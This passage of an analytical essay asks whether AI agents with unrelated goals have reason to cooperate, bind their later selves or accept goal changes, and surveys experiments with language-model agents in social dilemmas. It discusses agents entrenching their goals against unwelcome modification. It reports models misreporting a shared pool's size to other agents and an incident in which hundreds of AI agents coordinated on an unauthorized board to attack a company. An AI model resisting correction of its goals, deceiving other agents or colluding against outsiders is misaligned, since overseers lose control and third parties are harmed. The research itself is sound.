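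An agent that expects an unwelcome change to its goals generally has no instrumental reason to help its later self, unless that later self can undo its work. Suppose a machine that makes paperclips expects such a change, after which it would melt down 8 tons of paperclips for their wire unless it found 2 tons of loose wire in the yard. The machine should then leave the 2 tons there, just as it might pay a neighbor not to destroy its paperclips.

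*Parfit and the Russians* recounts Parfit's case of a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he changes his mind. Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) quotes the part of the case where he asks her to regard that later man as "only his corrupted later self." His ideals do fade, and he asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise. She thinks the man she made the promise to no longer exists, so nobody can release her from it.

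The young Russian uses the law and his wife's promise to impose his present goal on his later self, as the machine does when it entrenches its paperclip goal. He doesn't look for an arrangement that would suit both selves.

Whether his wife is right depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) thought that the connections between a person's earlier and later selves could be a matter of degree, although people commonly believe that any future person must be either us or someone else. He also thought that this affects what we should believe about morality. If he was right, a promise might lose some of its force when the person who made it or the person who received it has changed enough. Either maker could exploit this by claiming that the agent that made the agreement about the wire is gone. But the paperclip maker's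 instrumental reasons don't depend on who counts as the same agent, because it wants paperclips and doesn't care whether it is the one that makes them.

### Giving weight to later selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks people should take account of what their later selves will want. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he gives the example of Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to donate 10% of his payments to charity after he retires. Fernando would like to accept, and couldn't change his mind later, but he expects that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew contrasts him with Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less. If Giang spends more time with a friend who has the balance right, his values will probably move towards hers.

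Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and recommends choosing by a weighted average of their values. In the machine's case, let *w* be the weight on its later goal and 1 − *w* the weight on paperclips. Entrenching paperclips is worth 6(1 − *w*) + *w* = 6 − 5*w*, so the open rule is better if *w* is above 0.6. This assumes we can measure the two selves' values on the same scale, which Pettigrew also has to defend.

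An agent concerned only with means has no evident reason to give its later goal so much weight, or any. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew bases the weights on "something akin to a moral duty," which the paperclip maker does not recognize. Pettigrew thinks we owe future selves some consideration because our decisions affect them, and may owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for us.

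Pettigrew's theory of rationality does not fill this gap, because it requires only that the weights add up to one (Burri 2022, *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*). Pettigrew suggests that it is reasonable to give more weight to selves that are psychologically closer to the present one, which would favor Fernando's donation. Burri replies with the case of Fernanda, who now wants to spend the money on quirky portraits but knows that she will prefer charity when she retires. The same reasoning would favor committing the money to portraits, although her later values seem morally better. Under Pettigrew's theory, the paperclip maker could give its later goal no weight without breaking any rule of rationality.

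Engineers could still build an AI system that gives weight to later goals. *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* proposes this as a way to make a system corrigible, meaning that it lets humans change its goals. Such a system may prefer goals that are easy to satisfy. In the earlier example, a technician offered to make the paperclip maker want dust. The later nights were worth 27 by its old goal if it kept that goal, and 900 by the new goal if it changed. With a weight of *w* on the new goal, it should accept the change if 900*w* exceeds 27, so any weight above 3% is enough. The paper proposes a penalty meant to prevent this, either on what it calls "utility sweetening" or, alternatively, on effort.

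### When a partner's goals may change

Changeable goals also make agents less reliable partners. Suppose both makers follow grim trigger in the repeated game, with a weight of 0.9 on the next night. Each later night, the staple maker's goals have a chance *h* of changing so that it raids from then on. If the paperclip maker sees the change in time, it raids as well, and both get 1 a night.

The chance of a change then works like an extra discount. The benefits of cooperation reach the next night only if the staple maker's goals do too, so the effective weight falls from 0.9 to 0.9(1 − *h*). Cooperation still requires a weight of at least 0.5, which gives

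0.9(1 − *h*) ≥ 0.5, or *h* ≤ 0.44.

If the paperclip maker discovers the change only when the staple maker robs it, it gets 0 on that night and 1 on every night after, which is worth 9 from the night of the robbery. The value *V* of cooperating tonight is then given by

*V* = 3 + 0.9[(1 − *h*)*V* + 9*h*].

Raiding tonight is worth 14, as before. Cooperating is worth at least as much if *h* is no more than 0.36.

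This second figure assumes that the paperclip maker is sure of its neighbor tonight. If the change may already have happened, a raid also protects it from being robbed while it cooperates, and the limit falls to about 0.32. Less patient agents can tolerate less instability:

| Weight on the next night | Highest *h* if the change is seen in time | Highest *h* if it costs one exploited night |
|---|---|---|
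| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

A patient agent can therefore work with a very unstable partner, even one whose goals last less than three nights on average (*h* = 0.36). A change on a known date is worse for cooperation. If both makers know that the staple maker will turn into a raider on Thursday, Wednesday is in effect the last night of the game, and cooperation unravels backward from that night.

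The same happens if the paperclip maker's own goal may change. If it expects an unwelcome change with chance *h* each night, any wire it gets after the change is worthless by its present goal. Its effective weight is again 0.9(1 − *h*), so it has reason to cooperate only if *h* is at most 0.44. If both makers' goals may change, independently and with equal chances, the effective weight is 0.9(1 − *h*)² and *h* can be at most about 0.25.

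But a change of goal doesn't always turn an agent into a raider. A staple maker that starts to want nails still needs wire and would still lose from endless raiding, so repeated interaction gives it the same reason to leave its neighbor alone. Suppose the staple maker's goals change with a chance of 0.6 a night, but only one new goal in five would make it raid. Its chance of becoming a raider on a given night is then 0.12, well below the limit for a weight of 0.9. If it came to care only about the next minute, or about harming its neighbor, cooperation would end. An agreement can survive changes in its parties' goals if most of the goals they might acquire require what the agreement protects.

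### Constraints that outlast a goal

An agent can also try to bind its successors, meaning its own later versions and any agents that replace it. Suppose the paperclip maker's goal has a 50% chance of changing each night, while the staple maker's goal is stable. The paperclip maker's effective weight is 0.45, so repetition alone won't stop it from raiding, and the staple maker has no reason to trust it. Now suppose the paperclip maker can install a lock that keeps its trucks out of the staple maker's store for as long as the staple maker stays out of the paperclip maker's store. The lock works whatever the paperclip maker comes to want, so the staple maker cooperates if it can verify this.

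By the paperclip maker's present goal, cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − 0.45), or about 5.5, while mutual raiding is worth 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8. The instability of its goals therefore gives it an instrumental reason to bind its successors. The lock may set back the successors' goals, but the paperclip maker doesn't share those goals, so it doesn't count this as a loss.

The paperclip maker therefore loses little by making such promises, which should worry the staple maker. It could offer 40 tons of wire next month in return for 10 tons today. If it expects to want nails by then, it gains 10 tons and gives up nothing it cares about. It could sign a dozen similar contracts and leave its successor to deal with them. The successor would have strong reason to escape them, so the staple maker should accept only promises that the successor cannot undo and will have enough wire to keep.

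Some constraints survive a change of goal better than others. If the paperclip maker keeps its word because it has adopted honoring commitments as a final goal, the alteration that removes its interest in paperclips might remove this goal too. A program like FairBot doesn't refer to paperclips, so it could keep controlling the trucks while the rest of the system changed, provided the new system couldn't replace it. The content of the agreement also matters. An agreement to leave the other's wire alone still makes sense if the agent now makes nails, but an agreement to deliver a thousand boxes of paperclips may bind it to a task that no longer serves either side.

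Permanent limits can also harm both parties when circumstances change. One possible remedy is to make a limit revocable with the other party's consent, as the Russian's document was with his wife's. If the staple maker holds the key to the lock, a successor can't escape on its own, but the two can renegotiate whenever both would gain. This works only while the staple maker's goals still give it reason to guard the key, since a staple maker whose goals had changed might sell it to anyone who made an offer.

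### Learning a goal from those before and after

An agent that learns its goal might have a reason to respect others that doesn't depend on locks or retaliation. Petersen (2016) develops this idea in *Superintelligence as superethical*, replying to Bostrom. He observes that even "maximize paperclips" is far too vague to program. It doesn't specify whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometers long, simulated paperclips, or paperclip-shaped objects in a world with no paper left to clip. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so a superintelligence with a complex goal would have to learn what its goal is.

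This raises a puzzle that Petersen traces to Hume. Learning requires a standard of success, but any standard for correcting a final goal seems to be the agent's real final goal. Petersen's answer is that the standard can be coherence, a fit among the agent's beliefs, its plans and its possible goals. Coherence is definite enough to rule some goals out but too formal to be a goal itself. For example, a goal that both requires and forbids very small paperclips fails the test. His argument then runs as follows:

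1. A coherent agent's plans must fit with what its future self will want.
2. Copying and modification make it unclear which later program is the agent's future self and which is merely a descendant, so its plans must fit with all its successors.
3. The agent is itself a successor of the people who designed it, so its goal must also fit with theirs. They wanted paperclips that people could use.
4. Those designers are connected in similar ways to other people, so no sharp line separates their goals from everyone else's.
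5. The agent must therefore look for a goal that coheres with all of these goals, and such reasoning is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

Such an agent would also have reason to honor old agreements, because its predecessors' aims would help determine its own. Petersen finds each of his claims plausible but their conjunction much less so, and he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30%. For comparison, six independent claims that are each 82% likely have about a 30% chance of all being true.

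Petersen supports the first step with the philosopher Sharon Street's version of a case from Parfit. Hortense doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday, though she minds it as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. To save a little on anesthetic, she books painful operations for Tuesdays. But she knows she will want to cancel when the day arrives, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen takes this as a sign that she is more like two agents at war than like one agent.

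The example can also count against him. Present Hortense shows no concern for Tuesday Hortense and treats her as an opponent, which an agent that expects an unwelcome change has reason to do. Street notes that Hortense might avoid the trouble by booking the operation with anesthetic after all. She would then accommodate her later self because that self could ruin her plans. This gives her a reason to bargain with those who can resist, but not to adopt their goals as her own.

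The step from successors to predecessors, which Petersen presents as his own addition, is harder to accept. The paperclip maker wants its successors to share its goal because they will then make more paperclips, but it gains nothing more from its predecessors by sharing their goal. Its designers' intentions would matter to an agent whose goal is to do what they meant, such as the machine that makes whatever its owner prefers. Another agent could fully understand what its designers meant and have no motive to do it.

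The absence of a sharp line also doesn't establish as much as Petersen needs. Noon is different from midnight even though no exact moment separates day from night. Similarly, a long series of small changes could turn the paperclip maker into the staple maker, yet each can tell which of them now holds the wire. Coherence doesn't determine how much each party's goals should count when they conflict, either. Pettigrew's theory leaves a similar choice open, and an agent might settle it by giving its own goal nearly all the weight. Petersen acknowledges that Gibbard's coherent Caligula is a problem for anyone who thinks coherence is enough to make an agent ethical.

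Petersen also allows that a superintelligence might have a goal simple enough to need no learning. Engineers might specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and size, and tell the machine to make as many as possible. He accepts that his argument would offer no protection if this were enough to produce a superintelligence. The paperclip maker across the yard from the staple maker could be such a machine.

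## Compare the theory with experiments on AI agents

Suppose two AI agents in an experiment leave each other's wire alone. They may do so from habit, because they learned from text by people who mostly keep their word. They may have worked out that a raid would lose them later trade, or they may have bound themselves to cooperate. An experimenter can tell these explanations apart only by changing the situation. Agents acting from habit should still cooperate when they meet only once and a raid has no later consequences. Agents that calculate should cooperate when the game repeats and stop when they know they are in the last round. Agents that have bound themselves should cooperate even in the last round, provided their partners could tell beforehand that they were bound.

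An experiment on whether agents with arbitrary goals have reason to cooperate would also have to vary the agents' goals, their relative power and what they can verify about each other. Few studies vary more than one or two of these. Most use large language models, which makes it hard to rule out that the agents cooperate out of habit rather than for instrumental reasons. These models were probably trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma, so a model might play tit for tat just because that text described it winning a tournament.

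### Single meetings

In a public-goods game, each member of a group can contribute to a common fund. The fund grows and everyone gets an equal share, so each member does best by keeping its own money while the others contribute. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a single-round version in groups of four, with 100 trials per condition. Cooperation dropped sharply when the model had to reason step by step before answering, and also fell when the model reconsidered its first decision. The incentives were the same in every condition, so GPT-4o's initial generosity probably didn't come from working out what served its interests.

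More recent models show less of this generosity. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. When the models met only once, they all always defected, regardless of size or whether they reasoned first. The theory predicts this for two makers that meet once and can't bind themselves.

But models differ in ways that incentives can't explain. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that models in the same social dilemma split into egoistic and altruistic types, and that the split persisted when the experimenters changed the prompts. If two models reliably behave differently under the same incentives, their training must explain at least part of the difference. We can therefore learn little from such an altruistic model about what a paperclip maker has reason to do.

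### Whether reasoning models cooperate less

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with ordinary language models in a public-goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. If all seven agents shared one fund, an agent got back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, for each token it contributed.

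Agents could also choose a group with sanctions. Each member of that group received another 20 tokens and could spend one token to give another member one token or take three away. With these extra tokens, each agent would end a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed anything. The table shows some of the results and counts an agent as a free rider in any round when it contributed five tokens or fewer.

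| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B (ordinary) | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, medium setting (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o1-preview (reasoning, one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The o1-mini agents did badly both individually and as a group. However, all seven agents in a run used the same model, so each o1-mini agent played only with other free riders. A single o1-mini agent among six generous Llama agents might have earned more than any of them. The experimenters also gave the agents new identifiers every round, which made it hard to build a reputation or return a favor. The experiments took place in early 2025 with models that newer ones have since replaced, and o3-mini at its medium setting produced no free riders.

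The successful groups also differed from human ones. People in the original experiment used punishment more than rewards, by a ratio of 1.66 to 1, while every language model used rewards more. In the theory of repeated games, the threat of a penalty deters defection. We don't know whether a group that almost never punishes would keep cooperating if a determined free rider joined it.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer a different account of reasoning models in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. In their game, one agent can give up *c* so that another gains *b*. The giver becomes a receiver in the next round, but no two agents meet twice. If others help only those with a clean record, an agent that helps gives up *c* now and gains *b* one round later. It therefore has reason to help when *db* is at least *c*, where *d* is the weight it gives the next round. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 5, a weight of 0.2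 is enough.

This reason depends on others finding out what an agent did. When only the two parties know, a self-interested agent should never help. In that condition, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped, but GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time. When agents could broadcast messages about how others had behaved, cooperation increased, and groups gradually excluded persistent defectors. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning models withheld help when they could expect no return and gave it when a good reputation would benefit them. Ordinary chat models often helped even when helping didn't serve the goal the experimenters had given them.

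So better reasoning seems to make a model's cooperation depend more on incentives, which can increase or reduce cooperation. But some failures to cooperate don't come from selfish calculation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied tasks where agents lost nothing by helping, so they had no incentive to defect. Some models still fell well short of what perfect cooperation would have achieved, even in longer episodes.

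### Repetition

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) used the same payoffs as the two makers (5, 3, 1 and 0) and let the players talk. Each game lasted 15 rounds, but the players didn't know when it would end. Cooperation rates stayed between 89% and 95% throughout. The first version of the paper compared this with the theory's prediction that both players should always defect in games with a known end. A correction later noted that this prediction doesn't apply when the players don't know when the game will end. The high cooperation is consistent with the theory of repeated games, but the players may also just have a habit of being nice.

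Changing how the partner behaves is more informative. *SODE* (2026) set models against generous opponents and extortionate ones, which try to take more than their share. Reasoning models usually treated the two differently, but the size of the difference varied widely. On the study's measure, Qwen3-8B scored 0.53 and Olmo only 0.02. Among models trained mainly to follow instructions, Gemma cooperated about equally with both kinds of opponent, and Llama tended to cooperate more with extortionate ones. An agent that does this invites exploitation, and repeated play gives its partner no reason to stop. When the experimenters encouraged models to think about the long run, cooperation with generous opponents stayed high, but cooperation with extortionate ones still collapsed.

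*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that models became less inclined to cooperate when they could see more past rounds. This is surprising because a player needs some memory to punish a breach. In the study, seven models played four dilemmas and could see between 0 and 80 past rounds. They knew that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another, far above the weight of 0.5 that the two makers need for cooperation. One possible explanation is that a longer record preserves more old offenses, and the models keep responding to them, as grim trigger does after a single mistake.

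Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition was also much less effective when the models' partners varied, as one would expect from the example of a hundred makers.

### Agreements that bind

Tewolde and colleagues also gave the models two ways to change a single meeting. The first was a contract that moves payoffs between players depending on what they do. Suppose the makers agree that anyone who raids a cooperating neighbor gives that neighbor 2.5 tons. The raider's payoff falls from 5 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 it gets by cooperating. The victim's payoff rises from 0 to 2.5, which is more than the 1 it gets by raiding back. Cooperating is now better whatever the other maker does. Like the fine for raiders, this contract changes the agents' incentives, so it doesn't test whether they would cooperate when their incentives favor raiding.

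The second was a mediator, a third party to which players can hand over their decision and whose plan they know in advance. Suppose the mediator leaves the wire alone if both makers hand over their decisions, and raids on behalf of the one that did if only one does. Then the paperclip maker never does worse by using the mediator than by raiding. If the staple maker uses the mediator, the paperclip maker gets 3 by using it too and 1 by raiding. If the staple maker raids on its own, the paperclip maker gets 1 either way.

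Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation between capable models. In a simulation where higher-earning models became more common, cooperation increased further under the study's mechanisms. The models' explanations for their decisions usually included self-interest.

The mediator result is the best experimental evidence that agents with selfish goals will accept a cooperative constraint. A maker that hands its decision to a mediator gives up the chance to take two more tons from a neighbor that has done the same. But the players in the experiment could trust the mediator to carry out its announced plan. The two makers have no mediator, and would first have to build one or learn to verify each other's programs.

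### Models that read each other's code

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested whether language models can do this kind of verification. The models read the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the experimenters hid the programs' names, and 84% when they also scrambled the other names in the code. On Gauthier's account, constraint is advantageous at 77% accuracy if half the population is constrained, but requires 88% if only a tenth is. The comparison is rough because the models didn't have to predict how a program would treat a constrained partner. The programs also came from a public library and weren't written to fool a reader.

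The study then had a model called Kimi-K2 write programs that played against each other, again with the two makers' payoffs. Before writing each new program, an agent could read the one its opponent had used last time. The prompts created three types of agent:

- payoff maximizers, told only to maximize their score;
- cooperative maximizers, told to maximize it without deceiving or exploiting anyone;
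- deceptive maximizers, told to use deception where it helped.

The cooperative maximizer is close to a payoff maximizer that has accepted a cooperative constraint, so we can ask whether the constraint benefited it. In a simulation where higher-scoring types became more common, a population of cooperative maximizers was stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but so was a population of deceptive ones. The agents' programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat that relied more on past moves than on the opponent's code.

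The constraint did worse in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid collecting colored coins. A player gains one point for taking a coin of its own color and loses two when the other player takes one of that color. Payoff maximizers took over the whole population in this game. As in Danielson's tournaments, the best disposition depended on the game and the opponents. The study used only one model and ten runs for these games. It also assumed the players could see each other's real code, so it didn't test whether an agent could show one program and run another.

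### Shared resources and unequal power

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes GovSim, a 2024 simulation that made the shared-resource game popular in this field. Five agents, all using the same language model, harvest a common resource for 12 months and must avoid exhausting it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025), most models failed because they didn't foresee the long-term effects of their actions, and GPT-4o did best. More models succeeded when the prompt described what would happen if everyone took too much. That prompt changed neither the payoffs nor the agents' goals, which suggests that many failures came from poor reasoning about how to achieve those goals.

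Newer models can still fail in GovSim. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) used a version in which agents face collapse and can change their own rules. In one set of runs, groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents lasted longest, at 10.8 rounds on average, while Qwen 3.5 Flash groups lasted 2.8. With every model, fewer than two agents survived on average.

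In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent more power than the rest. Four agents share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. What they leave doubles after each round, up to a maximum of $120, so together they can take $60 a round without shrinking the pool. Each agent earns a third of a unit for every dollar it takes and a quarter of a unit for every dollar left in the pool. In a single round, an agent that takes a dollar therefore gains a twelfth of a unit, and each of the others loses a quarter of a unit.

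Borah compared four equal agents with three unequal arrangements. In the first, a boss moves last and can see what the others took. In the second, a king also moves last and can take everything that remains. In the third, the king also tells the others how large the pool is, and they cannot check. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds, in five runs per condition.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who reports the pool |
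|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all eleven models in the study, survival rates fell by an average of 64.9% when one agent, the "king", had more power than the others. Borah replaced the word "king" with a neutral label to check whether the word itself made models act out a familiar story. GPT-4o mini still destroyed the pool in every run, and GPT-4o still preserved it. Kings misreported the pool's size in 108 of 115 rounds, usually understating it so that the others would take less.

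For four of the six models in the table, the payoffs suggest that a strong agent does not do better by taking. GPT-5's groups earned 185 units in total under a king, while each agent in its equal groups earned about 231. Even if the king had received all 185, it would have earned less than an agent in an equal group. The same holds for Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini.

GPT-4o mini's king made the clearest mistake. In the first round, it took about $73 of the $76 that the others had left, which earned it about 25 units and destroyed the pool. If the others had kept taking the same amounts, it could have taken $15 a round and earned about 20 units in each of the 12 rounds, or about 240 in all. The model didn't use this better means even though it could identify it. In separate test questions, it always chose a sustainable amount and usually recognized that sustainable harvesting earns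 more over many rounds.

The kings that showed restraint aren't evidence of a constraint either. In the GPT-4o and o3 runs where the pool lasted to the end, the kings took little at first and a large share in the last round. All the agents knew how many rounds remained. A king that only wants the most for itself should behave this way, because the pool is worth preserving only while later harvests remain.

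People in the original experiment played one round, so a human king had no selfish reason to take less than everything. The others always left at least $30, but human kings took only $18.16 on average. GPT-4o's kings took a similar amount in their first round, $17.40, but they had their earnings from 11 more rounds to protect, so the similarity doesn't show that they had similar motives. Borah's weaker agents also couldn't talk, punish the king or form alliances, so, like Hume's defenseless creatures, they had no way to increase what the king lost by taking.

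### Different goals and cooperation against outsiders

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) tested language-model agents told to be either altruistic or selfish as they harvested a shared resource. When the resource was plentiful, groups of smaller models often survived longer if they were selfish, because altruistic groups sometimes took too little and starved. The agents' goals differed less than making paperclips differs from making staples, because all the agents needed the same resource to survive.

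In 2022, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo used reinforcement learning to train simple agents with unrelated goals in small grid worlds. They measured an agent's power as how much it could expect to achieve on average across many possible goals. Agents whose final goals did not conflict still tended to compete over useful positions. This supports instrumental convergence in the worlds they examined, but Harris and Suo didn't test whether agents would keep agreements. They also acknowledged that their model of a human and an AI suits the long-run limit better than the period leading up to it.

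A striking case of cooperation among AI agents arose outside any planned study of cooperation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, examines an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Agents can therefore cooperate with one another while harming outsiders, as the two makers would if they split the nail maker's wire.

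The table lists the main conditions in the theory and the studies that tested them.

| Condition | Studies |
|---|---|
| A single meeting | *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*; Tewolde and colleagues |
| Repeated meetings | *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*; *SODE*; *The Memory Curse*; Tewolde and colleagues |
| Reputation among changing partners | Zhu and colleagues; Tewolde and colleagues |
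| Penalties and rewards from other agents | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues |
| Handing a decision to a trusted mediator | Tewolde and colleagues |
| Reading a partner's real program | *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* |
| A partner that shows one program and runs another | Not covered by these studies |
| Unequal power | Borah |
| Bargaining over terms between unequal agents | Not covered by these studies |
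| Power that shifts after an agreement | Not covered by these studies |
| Different attitudes to other agents | *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*; *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* |
| Unrelated final goals | Harris and Suo, without agreements |
| Goals that change after an agreement | Not covered by these studies |
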